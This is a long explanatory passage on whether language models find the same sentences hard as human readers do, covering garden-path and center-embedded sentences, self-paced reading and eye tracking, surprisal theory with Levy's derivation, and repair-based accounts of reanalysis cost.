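# Do language models find the same sentences hard that humans do?

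## Hard sentences and how difficulty is measured in people and in models

Psycholinguistics, the experimental study of how people produce and understand language, relies heavily on sentences that are grammatical but hard to read. Readers slow down on them, go back over them, or misunderstand them, and these difficulties are evidence of how people work out who did what to whom as they read. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also process text from left to right, and they learn English from examples without being given a grammar. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tested people and models on the same sentences to find out whether the ones that are hard for people are also hard for models.

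People take longer to read hard sentences. An ordinary language model spends nearly the same amount of computation on every word, so it has no slowdown to measure. Researchers instead look for words to which the model assigns a low probability, or questions it answers wrongly.

### The sentences

A garden-path sentence first invites one reading, then rules it out with a later word, called the critical word (bold in the table). Each hard sentence has a control sentence, a near-copy without the difficulty, so researchers can measure the same words in both and subtract one result from the other. The garden paths and the driver sentences are slightly shortened from *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (2026), by Timkey, Huang and colleagues. The last two rows are lightly adapted from *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing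 Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), by Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant.

| Kind | Hard sentence | Control sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NP/S garden path | The suspect showed the file **deserves** further investigation. | The suspect showed that the file **deserves** further investigation. |
| NP/Z garden path | Because the suspect changed the file **deserves** further investigation. | Because the suspect changed, the file **deserves** further investigation. |
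| MV/RR garden path | The suspect sent the file **deserves** further investigation. | The suspect who was sent the file **deserves** further investigation. |
| Object relative | The driver who the kids followed wondered about the location of a hotel. | The driver who followed the kids wondered about the location of a hotel. (subject relative) |
| Single center embedding | The banker that the barber praised climbed the hill. | The banker that you praised climbed the hill. |
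| Double center embedding | The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat down. | The student liked the teacher that called the man that sat down. |

In the NP/S sentence, a reader first takes the file to be what the suspect showed, then has trouble at "deserves", which has no subject until the reader reinterprets "the file" as the subject of a new clause. The label names the two things that can follow "showed", a noun phrase (NP) or a sentence (S). The NP/Z sentence at first seems to be about a suspect who changed the file. At "deserves", the reader has to end the opening clause at "changed", which then has no object (the "zero", or Z, in the label) and presumably means that the suspect changed clothes. In the MV/RR sentence, "sent" looks like the main verb (MV), which leaves no role for "deserves" until the reader reinterprets "sent the file" as a reduced relative clause (RR),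 meaning that somebody sent the file to the suspect.

People find these three progressively harder. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, tested 2,000 people and found average slowdowns, relative to the controls, of 64 milliseconds (ms) for NP/S, 150 ms for NP/Z and 202 ms for MV/RR. Slowdowns for individual NP/Z sentences ranged from 59 to 258 ms, and about a third of the NP/S sentences caused no detectable slowdown. A grammatical error ("the doctors stops working") slowed readers by 57 ms, so a grammatical sentence can slow readers more than three times as much as an ungrammatical one.

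The two driver sentences use the same words, but the driver follows the kids in the subject relative and the kids follow the driver in the object relative. Readers of the object relative have trouble inside the relative clause, somewhere between "the kids" and "followed", and the exact word depends partly on how difficulty is measured.

Center embedding means placing a clause inside another clause, so that it separates the outer subject from its verb. The driver sentences do this once, with a clause between "the driver" and "wondered". So does the banker sentence, where the reader reaches two verbs in a row and has to track which of two people praised and which climbed. Its control keeps the embedding and only replaces "the barber" with "you". The comparison therefore isolates the difficulty of holding two similar nouns in mind from the difficulty of the embedding itself. With double embedding,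 three subjects come before the first verb, and readers get confused at "liked called sat down".

### What the human measures record

Huang and colleagues used self-paced reading, in which dashes hide the sentence and each key press reveals the next word and hides the previous one. A computer records the time between presses. The method works over the internet, so a single study could collect 25 minutes of reading from each of 2,000 people.

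The method has a drawback, particularly for garden paths, because a confused reader cannot look back. Readers have to correct any mistake from memory, and a single reading time combines the time spent recognizing a word, fitting it into the sentence and recovering from a mistake. Difficulty with one word also tends to show up in the reading time of the next, an effect that psycholinguists call spillover. The slowdowns above were measured on the word after the critical word. van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, found that the predictability of a word had no reliable effect on the time readers spent on that word, only on the time they spent on the three words after it.

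The size of the slowdown also varies between experiments. NP/Z sentences slowed readers by 28 ms on average in the data that van Schijndel and Linzen analyzed, by 70 ms in an older laboratory study, and by 150 ms in Huang and colleagues' study. Part of the difference comes from how the slowdown was calculated, since the 28 ms is an average over three words and the 150 ms comes from the single word with the largest effect. Huang and colleagues suspect that practice also plays a part, because people get used to a construction they see repeatedly, and their participants saw only four sentences of each kind among 92. The human slowdown for a construction therefore depends on the experiment, which matters when testing whether a model can match it.

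Eye tracking lets people read a whole sentence normally while a camera follows the eye. Schotter and Dillon (2025), in *A beginner's guide to eye tracking for psycholinguistic studies of reading*, describe what the record looks like. The eyes rest on one spot for 200 to 250 ms on average, then jump about seven to nine letters. Readers skip some 30% of words altogether, and 10 to 15% of jumps go backward to an earlier word. (The literature calls these jumps regressions, a word that also names a statistical method, so "backward eye movement" is safer.)

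An eye-tracking record contains much more than a button press. Suppose a reader reaches "deserves" in the MV/RR sentence, rests there for 260 ms, jumps back to "sent" for 300 ms, moves to "file" for 200 ms, and looks at "deserves" again for 220 ms before moving on. The first-pass time on the critical word is 260 ms, and the reader makes one backward eye movement from it. The time from first landing on "deserves" until the eyes move past it, including the rereading, is 980 ms. A theory could predict the 260 ms correctly and get the 980 ms badly wrong, and researchers using only self-paced reading could not detect the error.

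The richer record is also harder to interpret. A skipped word has no first-pass time, although readers partly process it from the side of their vision. Backward movements have several possible causes. Schotter and Dillon note that most are short and correct an overshoot. Others may serve to check a misread word or structure, and some may only give the reader time to sort things out without taking in anything new. Schotter and Dillon warn against assuming that any one measure corresponds to one mental process. They also warn against the temptation to try every measure, because a researcher who does so will eventually find a difference by chance.

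Neither method shows what the reader ended up believing, so experimenters also ask comprehension questions. After "The little girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", Huang and colleagues asked whether the girl fed the lamb. The correct answer is no, because someone fed the lamb to her. People answered such questions correctly 44% of the time for MV/RR sentences and 37% for NP/Z sentences, while the same people got 91% on ordinary sentences. Guessing would give 50%, so many readers evidently finished with the wrong reading.

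People answer after the sentence ends, so their answers don't show where in the sentence the difficulty arose. Answers also depend on things other than the sentence, such as time pressure. Amouyal and colleagues flashed each word for 400 ms, gave people five seconds to respond, and counted a late response as an error. Their participants averaged 28% correct across seven difficult constructions, and time pressure may partly explain that low score. Researchers also disagree about how to score some answers.

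The simplest and least precise measure of difficulty is the acceptability rating, in which people say how good a sentence sounds, often on a numerical scale. Amouyal and colleagues note that people often judge double center embeddings ungrammatical, although the grammar allows them, so a low rating could mean either that a sentence breaks a rule or that it overloads the reader. Implausible content can also lower a rating. Huang and colleagues used a seven-point scale to collect ratings of plausibility, not acceptability, to make sure that their control sentences described believable events.

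### What a language model computes

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and their probabilities add up to one. To write anything, including its replies in a conversation, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

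$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{preceding words})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with probability 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and a word with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, and a word that is certain has a surprisal of zero. When the model's vocabulary splits a word into pieces, the word's surprisal is the sum of the surprisals of its pieces. If the first piece has probability 1/8 and the second has probability 1/4 given the first, the whole word has probability 1/32 and a surprisal of 3 + 2 = 5 bits. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) scores whole words this way.

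Long before they had language models, psycholinguists estimated how predictable a word was by giving people the beginning of a sentence and asking for the next word. This works for likely words but not for the critical word of a garden-path sentence, which may have a probability of one in 250,000. Van Schijndel and Linzen point out that estimating such a small probability could take millions of volunteers. A language model can compute it immediately, but the result may not match the probability for human readers.

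A grammatical sentence can have a low probability because it is long, contains rare words or describes something odd. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) treats the probability of a string of words as the result of two hidden causes, the message and whether its form is grammatical. Comparing two sentences that differ in one small feature holds most other influences on probability constant. Research on difficulty uses control sentences for the same reason. The difference between the surprisal of "deserves" in the garden path and in the control is much more informative than either value alone.

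### From bits to milliseconds

To compare a model with a reader, researchers need to know how many milliseconds of reading time each extra bit of surprisal adds. If the rate were 3 ms per bit, a word with probability 1/1024 should take 24 ms longer to read than a word with probability 1/4, because it has 8 more bits of surprisal. Published estimates for self-paced reading are close to this rate. Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy estimated about 4 ms per bit in 2013, and van Schijndel and Linzen estimated about 2 ms after adding up the delays that spill over onto later words.

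Huang and colleagues estimated the rate from 40 filler sentences, which are ordinary sentences mixed into the experiment, taken here from a collection of everyday published prose. They fitted a statistical model that predicts each filler word's reading time from its surprisal, length, frequency and position in the sentence. The model also included the surprisal, length and frequency of the three preceding words, to account for spillover. They then applied the fitted rates to the hard sentences and their controls, which they had not used in the fitting.

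Suppose "deserves" has a probability of 1/4096 in a garden path and 1/64 in the control. That is 12 bits versus 6, so at 3 ms per bit, a rate estimated from easy sentences, the predicted slowdown is 18 ms. If readers slow down by about 18 ms, unpredictability is enough to explain it. If they slow down by 150 ms, either something besides unpredictability is slowing them down or the model's probabilities differ from their expectations. This reasoning assumes that each bit adds the same delay in easy and hard sentences. Anyone who thinks unpredictability explains all of the slowdown must accept that assumption, so a rate from easy sentences is a fair test of their view.

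### Two ways of testing a model

Surprisal is calculated directly from a model's probabilities. The alternative is to prompt the model with a question. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares the two methods using examples like "The keys to the cabinet". The direct method gives the model that fragment and checks whether "are" gets a higher probability than "is". The prompting method puts the fragment inside a request to say which word is likely to come next, then compares the probabilities of the same two words as answers. A model that handled the request perfectly would give identical probabilities with both methods.

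In the six models Hu and Levy tested, measuring probabilities directly generally gave similar or better results than asking the model a question, and the two methods agreed less the further the question strayed from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that failing such a question is not good evidence that a model lacks a piece of grammar, because answering requires both knowing the grammar and being able to report on it. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* similarly argues that this extra demand can hide what smaller models can do.

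It is not settled whether the two methods measure the same ability. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested whether a model's answers to questions such as "Is the following sentence grammatically correct?" draw on its own internal probabilities, and found no sign that they do. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) cautions that this conclusion rests on null results. It also allows that models that can do the task may be using real knowledge of language, but a different part of it from the part that generates their text.

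Comprehension questions escape some of this. "Did the man hunt the deer?" is about an event and requires no opinion about English, and people can answer exactly the same question, which makes for a more direct comparison than any conversion of bits into milliseconds. The wording around the question can still sway a model. Amouyal and colleagues therefore put each item to each model eight times, with two sets of instructions and four orderings of worked examples, none of which contained the hard constructions, and averaged the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. (Models that first write out a chain of reasoning got one attempt, because of the expense.)

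The two methods have also been applied to different models. Measuring surprisal requires access to a model's probabilities, which companies limit. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users obtain probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of its models. Reading-time studies therefore mostly rely on open models. Timkey and colleagues, for instance, used models including GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Pythia, a family of research models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Studies that ask models questions can include more advanced systems. The 31 models tested by Amouyal and colleagues include GPT-5, since superseded, as well as open families such as Llama and Qwen. Findings that surprisal falls short of human slowdowns therefore usually come from GPT-2 or similar models, while findings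 that models misread garden paths may come from GPT-5, so together they don't describe any single system.

There are three competing explanations for why people find some sentences hard. On the unpredictability view, a hard word is an unlikely word, and surprisal measures all of the difficulty. The reanalysis view adds a separate difficulty, that of giving up one grammatical reading and building another. On the memory view, the difficulty comes from linking a word to earlier words it depends on, which is hard for people but may be easy for a model. These views can be combined, and *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) keeps the idea of shifting expectations but counts only shifts that concern sentence structure. The views differ on five disputed questions: how much of the garden-path slowdown predictability explains; where people and models slow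 down in object relatives and center embeddings; whether models that are smaller or retain less of the earlier text are closer to people; whether models misunderstand the sentences that people misunderstand; and what happens inside a model when it processes the critical word. The first question is still open, even though it is the most heavily studied. Off-the-shelf models badly underestimate the garden-path slowdown, but *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) reports that models with extra training on garden-path sentences can match human slowdowns on new ones.

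## The view that hard words are unpredictable words

The idea that unpredictability explains all of the difficulty is called surprisal theory. *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001) proposed it, and *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* (Levy, 2007) gave it the mathematical justification that later work usually cites. Levy's paper is usually dated 2008, when it appeared in a journal. The theory is still influential enough that Hale's paper won a Test of Time Award from the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2026.

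Hale and Levy both assume that readers keep many possible structures in mind at once. After "The suspect showed the file", a reader still considers both that the file is the thing shown and that it is the subject of a new clause, but favors the first. Each new word rules out some possibilities and makes others more likely, and the effort of reading it depends on how far it shifts the reader's beliefs. On this view, a garden path is a case where one word shifts them a long way.

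Hale worked this out for the best-known garden path, "The horse raced past the barn fell", an MV/RR sentence about a horse that somebody raced past a barn. He wrote a small grammar in which every rule has a probability, and estimated the important probabilities from 500 sentences of newspaper text. In that sample, noun phrases with a reduced relative clause were about seven times rarer than plain ones like "the horse". His parser, a program that works out which structures a grammar allows, tracked every structure compatible with the words so far. None of the first six words had a surprisal above 1 bit. "Fell" had 5.9 bits, a probability of about 1 in 60, because it fits only structures that use the rare reduced-relative rule. The parser never revised its analysis, because it had kept the correct structure from the start at a low probability.

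### Why a shift in beliefs equals surprisal

Hale derived surprisal by adding up the probabilities of the structures that a word rules out. Levy started from how much a word shifts the reader's beliefs and proved that the size of this shift equals the word's surprisal.

Let $T$ stand for a complete structure, meaning a whole sentence to its last word together with its grammatical analysis. Before the sentence starts, each $T$ has some probability $P(T)$. After $k$ words, every structure that doesn't begin with those words drops to zero. The others keep their relative sizes, and dividing by their total makes them add up to one again:

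$$P_k(T) = \frac{P(T)}{P(w_1 \ldots w_k)}$$

The denominator is the total probability of all the structures that begin with those $k$ words. One word later, the structures that still fit have the probability

$$P_{k+1}(T) = \frac{P(T)}{P(w_1 \ldots w_{k+1})}$$

Dividing the second equation by the first cancels $P(T)$:

$$\frac{P_{k+1}(T)}{P_k(T)} = \frac{P(w_1 \ldots w_k)}{P(w_1 \ldots w_{k+1})} = \frac{1}{P(w_{k+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_k)}$$

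$T$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so every structure that is compatible with the new word becomes more probable by the same factor, which depends only on how likely the word was.

Levy measures the overall shift with relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each structure, take the logarithm of the factor by which its probability changed, then average these logarithms, weighting each structure by its new probability:

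$$D(P_{k+1} \,\|\, P_k) = \sum_T P_{k+1}(T) \log_2 \frac{P_{k+1}(T)}{P_k(T)}$$

The logarithm is the same for every surviving structure and the new probabilities add up to one, so the average equals that logarithm, $-\log_2 P(w_{k+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_k)$, which is the surprisal of the word.

Suppose a reader is considering two structures, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The next word is impossible under the first and has a probability of 0.02 under the second. Its overall probability is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, so its surprisal is $\log_2 1000$, or about 9.97 bits. The reader's beliefs change by the same amount. Before the word, the combination of the second structure and this word had a probability of 0.001. Afterwards it is certain, so its probability has risen by a factor of 1,000.

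The beliefs have to include the words as well as the grammar for this to work. The second structure on its own goes from 0.05 to 1, a factor of 20, which is only 4.32 bits. The remaining 5.64 bits are there because this word was only one of many that could have come next in that structure. (*Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, which the first section mentioned, proposes counting only the first part.)

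A different word might have a probability of 0.001 under both structures. It gives no evidence about which structure is right, so their probabilities stay at 0.95 and 0.05. Its surprisal is still 9.97 bits, so according to surprisal theory it should be exactly as hard to read as the word that overturned the reader's favoured structure. This is probably the theory's most contestable prediction, and garden-path experiments are a good way to test it.

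### The attractions, and two soft spots

The main attraction of this view is its simplicity. People read "stamp" faster in "He mailed the letter without a stamp" than in a sentence that gave them no reason to expect it, and any theory of reading has to explain that. Van Schijndel and Linzen argue that if predictability can also account for the slowdown in garden-path sentences, there is no reason to add a repair process that plays no part in reading other sentences. Surprisal theory also leaves very little room for adjustment. Levy estimated the thousands of probabilities in his grammars from text, so the only number left to fit to human readers was the difficulty that each bit of surprisal adds.

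The theory also does not depend on a particular grammar. Two very different grammars predict the same reading times if they assign the same probabilities to words. Levy calls surprisal a "causal bottleneck" because structure can affect difficulty only through the probability of the next word. Researchers can therefore use a language model with no explicit grammar as a stand-in for a reader. Critics say the bottleneck hides what the structures themselves contribute.

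Surprisal theory makes some correct predictions that are not obvious. In many German clauses the verb comes last, and the theory suggests that more material before the verb should make it easier rather than harder to read, because each extra phrase narrows down what can still come. In an experiment by Lars Konieczny that Levy reanalyzed, readers spent 514 ms on the final verb of a sentence meaning "He escorted the delegate", 477 ms when "to the lectern" came before the verb, and 463 ms when the phrase was "to the large lectern". Surprisal from Levy's grammar fell in the same order, from 15.99 to 15.41 to 15.35 bits. The direction is right, but 0.64 bits is a tiny change compared with the 51 ms drop in reading time. Levy's grammar used only categories such as "verb" and "prepositional phrase", so it presumably missed much of the information that the extra words gave readers about which verb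 was coming.

One weakness is the assumption that a large change in beliefs takes more work than a small one. A reviewer of Levy's paper pointed out that this need not be so. A computer, for example, can replace 0.05 with 1 as quickly as with 0.06. Levy replied that the brain plausibly stores these probabilities as levels of activation, and that larger physical changes use more resources. The proof doesn't depend on the assumption, but applying it to reading times does.

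The other is the number of structures, since most sentence openings have infinitely many possible continuations and nobody could store them as a list. Levy suggests that a parser represents them implicitly. He adds that readers who kept only the best few analyses would still show nearly the same pattern, because in typical sentences a few analyses account for most of the probability. That seems reasonable for typical sentences, but in a garden-path sentence the correct analysis is one of the unlikely ones. A reader who had dropped it would have no analysis that fits the critical word, and would have to go back and look for the correct one.

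### Evidence from ordinary text

If effort is proportional to surprisal, reading time should depend on the logarithm of a word's probability. The simplest rival theory is that readers guess the next word and lose a fixed amount of time if they are wrong. Average reading time would then depend on the probability itself. Words with probabilities of 1/1,000 and 1/10,000 would take practically the same time to read, because readers would almost never guess either. Under surprisal theory, the second word has 3.3 more bits of surprisal and should take noticeably longer to read.

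In *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, Smith and Levy (2013) tested this on the eye movements of 10 people who each read about 51,500 words of British newspaper text, and on the self-paced reading times of 35 students who read short passages. They estimated each word's probability mainly from counts of three-word sequences in a large collection of British English, then related probability to reading time with a statistical method that can fit a curve of almost any shape. The relationship was logarithmic over six orders of magnitude, down to a probability of one in a million. Going from one in 100,000 to one in a million slowed readers by as much as going from one in 10 to one in 100.

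Eye tracking and self-paced reading showed nearly the same total slowdown, but in different places. In eye tracking, readers slowed down on the word itself and the next one. In self-paced reading, they slowed down on the three words after it. Nine of the ten eye-tracked readers individually showed the logarithmic pattern.

This rules out simple guessing, but it doesn't show that readers are updating beliefs about sentence structure, because other processes could also produce a logarithmic relationship. Smith and Levy themselves offer one, in which people process a word in small pieces and each piece takes longer the less predictable it is. The probabilities of the pieces multiply to give the probability of the word, while the times add up. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Smith and Levy prove that with enough pieces, the total time approaches a logarithmic function of the word's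 probability, almost regardless of how time depends on probability for a single piece.

Most of the early evidence came from English speakers reading English. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, used eye-tracking records from native speakers of Korean, Turkish, Hebrew, Finnish and seven Indo-European languages, with 29 to 54 readers for each. Everyone read translations of the same 12 encyclopedia-style articles. For each language, the researchers fitted two statistical models of reading times, one using basic properties of the words, such as length, and the other also using their surprisal. In all eleven languages, the model with surprisal better predicted reading times that had not been used to fit it. Assuming a constant number of milliseconds per bit of surprisal worked as well as using more flexible curves.

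Wilcox and colleagues also found that in most of the languages, reading times depended on how surprising the next word was expected to be, independently of how surprising it turned out to be. Readers seem to set aside more time for a word in advance when they can't tell what it will be. This fits the general idea that expectations control reading, but it means that the surprisal of the actual word doesn't fully explain reading times.

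Not every study has found a logarithmic relation. Brothers and Kuperberg (2021), in *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, used sentences written for the study and estimated word probabilities by asking people to supply the next word, instead of using a model. Their self-paced reading times fitted the guessing pattern better than the logarithmic one. But, as the first section explained, people's answers are a poor guide to very small probabilities, where the two accounts differ most.

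Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, addressed the dispute using six English datasets with over 2.2 million data points. They got word probabilities from five models, ranging from simple word counts to GPT-3, and compared how well several curves fitted data they had held back. Overall, the logarithmic curve fitted better than both the guessing pattern and steeper alternatives, and a curve free to take any shape did no better. With probabilities from the two largest models, a somewhat steeper curve fitted better, but those models also fitted human reading worse than the small version of GPT-2, an odd result that a later section discusses. When Shain and colleagues reanalyzed Brothers and Kuperberg's own data with GPT-2 probabilities, the logarithmic curve fitted better there too.

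Buggy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic, Not Linear*, then tracked the eyes of new readers as they read Brothers and Kuperberg's sentences. They found a clear logarithmic relation between a word's predictability and reading time, both for the first look at the word and for the total time before the eyes moved on. The evidence now seems to favor the logarithmic view, at least for reading.

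A good average fit over many thousands of words doesn't settle what happens in garden paths, because a small number of words could still behave differently. Shain and colleagues call surprisal an important cause of difficulty but say they don't claim it is the only one, and they list garden paths among the effects that may need another explanation.

### Garden paths in early neural models

The grammars that Hale and Levy used were either tiny or rather crude. By the late 2010s, neural networks could predict words much better, and most had no built-in grammar. Researchers wanted to know whether such a network would show a garden-path effect. If it had learned only which words tend to follow which, the critical word might be no more surprising in the garden-path sentence than in the control.

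*Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) tested four networks. Three were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. This was the standard design before GPT-2 and its successors. Two of the three had learned from about 90 million and 800 million tokens of text, and the third from only about a million. The fourth network had learned from the same million tokens with their grammatical structure marked, and it built an explicit tree of that structure as it read.

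The researchers wrote 32 sets of NP/Z sentences, such as "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle". The control version of this sentence had a comma after "scratched". In all four networks, "took off" had higher surprisal without the comma, though the effect was very small in the recurrent network with little training.

A missing comma could raise surprisal without any misreading of the structure, so each set also had a version with "struggled" in place of "scratched". Nobody can struggle a vet, so a reader who knows the verb shouldn't take "the vet" as its object, and the garden path should shrink or vanish. It did shrink in the two networks with the most training. In the other two there was no reliable difference between the verbs, so their garden-path effect is much weaker evidence that they had parsed the sentence one way and then found it to be wrong.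 (Researchers have also disputed whether people use this kind of knowledge about verbs quickly enough for it to help.)

The networks also handled other aspects of sentence structure inconsistently. An opening such as "As the doctor studied the textbook" needs a main clause after it, so a full stop there should be more surprising than it would be without the "As". Only two of the four networks in Futrell and colleagues' tests reliably showed this difference in surprisal. The size of the training data didn't explain which networks failed, because one of the two that did was trained on 800 million tokens. The slightly earlier *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects* (2018) reported that two English recurrent networks kept track of being inside a relative clause and could partly use a verb's form as a cue that a reduced relative clause was starting. Neither had learned the rules for words like "himself",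 or for words like "any" that need a negative or similar context.

These networks are long out of date, so their failures are weak evidence about current models, but their successes still matter for surprisal theory. They showed that a program trained only to predict words can assign high surprisal to the critical word of a garden path, and the better networks did so partly for the right reason. But a network passes this kind of test if its effect goes in the right direction, however small or large the effect is.

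### How large the slowdown should be

In the strong form of surprisal theory, sentence structure affects difficulty only through the probability of each word. This version also predicts the size of the slowdown in garden-path sentences, because a given increase in surprisal should add as much reading time there as it does in easy sentences. The weaker view, that surprisal is one cause of difficulty among several, doesn't require this.

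In the two-structure example, the control sentence might contain an extra word such as "that", which leaves only the second structure. The critical word then has a probability of 0.02, or a surprisal of 5.64 bits, compared with 9.97 bits in the garden path. The difference of 4.32 bits comes entirely from the change in structure. At 4 ms per bit, readers should take about 17 ms longer on the word in the garden path.

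Many measured slowdowns are larger than that. Van Schijndel and Linzen worked backward from the 70 ms slowdown that an older laboratory study found for NP/Z sentences. At 4 ms per bit, 70 ms requires 17.5 bits, so the critical word would have to be about 185,000 times less likely in the garden path than in the control. Before reaching that word, readers would have to give the correct structure a probability of about 1 in 185,000, rather than the 1 in 20 in the example.

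The strong form must also explain why NP/Z sentences slow people down more than NP/S sentences do. A theory with a repair process can attribute this to some repairs being harder than others. Surprisal theory has no repair process, so it can explain the difference only if the critical word loses more probability in NP/Z sentences than in NP/S sentences, relative to their controls.

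## The view that correcting a wrong reading has its own cost

If one unlikely word can't account for a delay of 70 or 150 ms, the obvious explanation is that readers also spend time repairing their first reading, a process that surprisal theory leaves out. This idea is older than surprisal theory, and later researchers have mostly built on or argued with the version in Frazier and Rayner's (1982) *Making and Correcting Errors during Sentence Comprehension*. On their account, readers build a single structure for the sentence. When that structure fails at the critical word, readers have to find another, which adds to any delay from the word being unexpected.

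Two preferences decide which structure readers build first. Late closure means attaching each new word to the phrase or clause already being built. Readers of the NP/Z sentence "Since Jay always jogs a mile seems like a short distance to him" therefore first take "a mile" as the object of "jogs". Minimal attachment means choosing the analysis that adds the fewest branching points to the sentence's tree. Readers of the NP/S sentence "The city council argued the mayor's position was incorrect" therefore first take "the mayor's position" as the object of "argued", because starting a new clause would add more branching points. Both preferences depend on the shape of the tree and not on frequency.

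Frazier and Rayner tracked the eyes of 16 students reading 32 sentences of these two general kinds, without commas. Readers did not reliably slow down on the ambiguous phrase, though they should have if they were working out both analyses side by side. In the late-closure set, average reading time was 60 ms per letter before the ambiguous phrase, 66 ms on it (not a reliable difference) and 80 ms on the words that settled the structure. The slowdown began with the first fixation on those words. When the ambiguous phrase was long and the preferred reading was wrong, that fixation averaged 301 ms, compared with 236 ms for the one just before it.

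This is good evidence that readers don't treat both analyses as equally likely, but surprisal theory doesn't require them to. A reader who gives one structure a probability of 95% and the other 5% would also read the ambiguous phrase easily and slow down at the critical word. The reading times alone therefore don't show that people keep only one structure.

### How readers might repair a sentence

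Frazier and Rayner compared three things readers might do when their first interpretation of a sentence fails. They might go back to the beginning and start over, retrace their decisions one by one from the point of failure, or work out from the nature of the failure where they went wrong and change only that part.

The eye movements mostly fitted selective repair. About half of all backward movements landed in the ambiguous phrase, and about a third of the total went there directly from the words that exposed the mistake. When readers returned to the beginning, they had almost always reached the end of the sentence first, and they showed no sign of moving back step by step. Some readers paused for a long time without looking back and seemed to recover, so repair doesn't always show up as backward movement. Frazier and Rayner admit that sorting these patterns was partly subjective, and backward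 movements have other causes, as the first section explained.

Selective repair could explain why some garden paths are much worse than others. In "The linguists knew the solution to the problem would not be easy", "would" has no subject, but the noun phrase right before it can serve as one, so the reader can easily see how to fix the mistake. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", "fell" also lacks a subject, but its subject is the whole phrase "the horse raced past the barn", which the reader has not built as a phrase. The mistake happened several words earlier, at "raced", and nothing about "fell" indicates that. Frazier and Rayner conclude that such a sentence misleads the reader first about its structure and then about how to correct the misreading.

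Longer ambiguous phrases also made recovery harder. Frazier and Rayner suggest that readers had already started to interpret the meaning of the wrong structure, so they had more to undo.

Later theories added that a reader can recover without rereading, by backtracking mentally while staying on the critical word (covert reanalysis), or can reject the sentence quickly without trying to repair it ("triage"). *Online revision process in clause-boundary garden-path sentences* argues that people in self-paced reading experiments repair selectively, on the grounds that its participants spent an average of only 700 to 750 ms on the critical region, too little time to rebuild a whole sentence from memory. But that average could hide a minority of much longer pauses.

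### Rare but large delays

Repair theories give a reason to expect such a minority. In these theories, a repair delays only readers who adopt the wrong structure, notice the failure and try to fix it. Readers who happen to choose the right structure, or who aren't reading attentively, have no such delay. An average slowdown of 150 ms could therefore consist of 450 ms on a third of readings and nothing on the rest. In the simplest form of surprisal theory, all readers with the same expectations slow down by about the same small amount every time.

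Paape and Vasishth (2022) turned this into a statistical model in *Estimating the True Cost of Garden Pathing*. They argue that comparing average reading times systematically underestimates how long a repair takes, because the averages include inattentive readings, readings in which the reader made no mistake, and triage. Their model treats each reading as a series of steps that each happen with some probability, and it estimates those probabilities and the time each step takes. A follow-up with 319 participants, *Context ameliorates but does not eliminate garden-pathing*, found that the preceding context affects both how often readers choose the wrong structure and how long the repair takes.

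The newest version of the model comes from Paape, Linzen and Vasishth (2026), in *Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms*. They combined six experiments on NP/Z and MV/RR sentences. The experiments used eye tracking, self-paced reading with and without the option to go back, and the Maze task, in which people build a sentence by repeatedly choosing between a word that fits and one that doesn't. The model uses reading times, rereading and end-of-sentence answers together. For example, a slow reading followed by a correct answer suggests a successful repair. The model also allows for readers who parse "While the team trained the striker wondered" correctly but still answer that the team trained the striker, because that seems likely. It leaves out triage, because including it had not improved the fit.

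| Step | Estimate (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| The reader is paying attention | 90–92% of readings |
| An attentive reader goes wrong in a control sentence | 18–20% |
| Increase in that chance in a garden-path sentence | 42–55 percentage points |
| Delay from going wrong, before any repair | 11–18 ms |
| Further delay from covert repair | 441–494 ms |
| The reader postpones covert repair to the following region | 65–70% |
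| Covert repair succeeds | 40–43% |
| Repair by rereading succeeds | 67–74% |

The 11 to 18 ms is about what three to six bits of surprisal would add at the usual conversion rates. A covert repair adds roughly 30 times as much, but the effect on the average is smaller because only some readings involve one. In ordinary self-paced reading, where nobody can look back, the midpoints of the estimates imply that a garden path causes an extra repair in the region after the critical one on about 30% of readings (0.91 × 0.485 × 0.675). At 467 ms each, these repairs add about 140 ms to the average. Huang and colleagues measured average slowdowns of 150 and 202 ms on the word after the critical word for these two constructions. Occasional long repairs can therefore produce average slowdowns of roughly the observed size, although this is not an independent test because the same data helped to fit the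 model.

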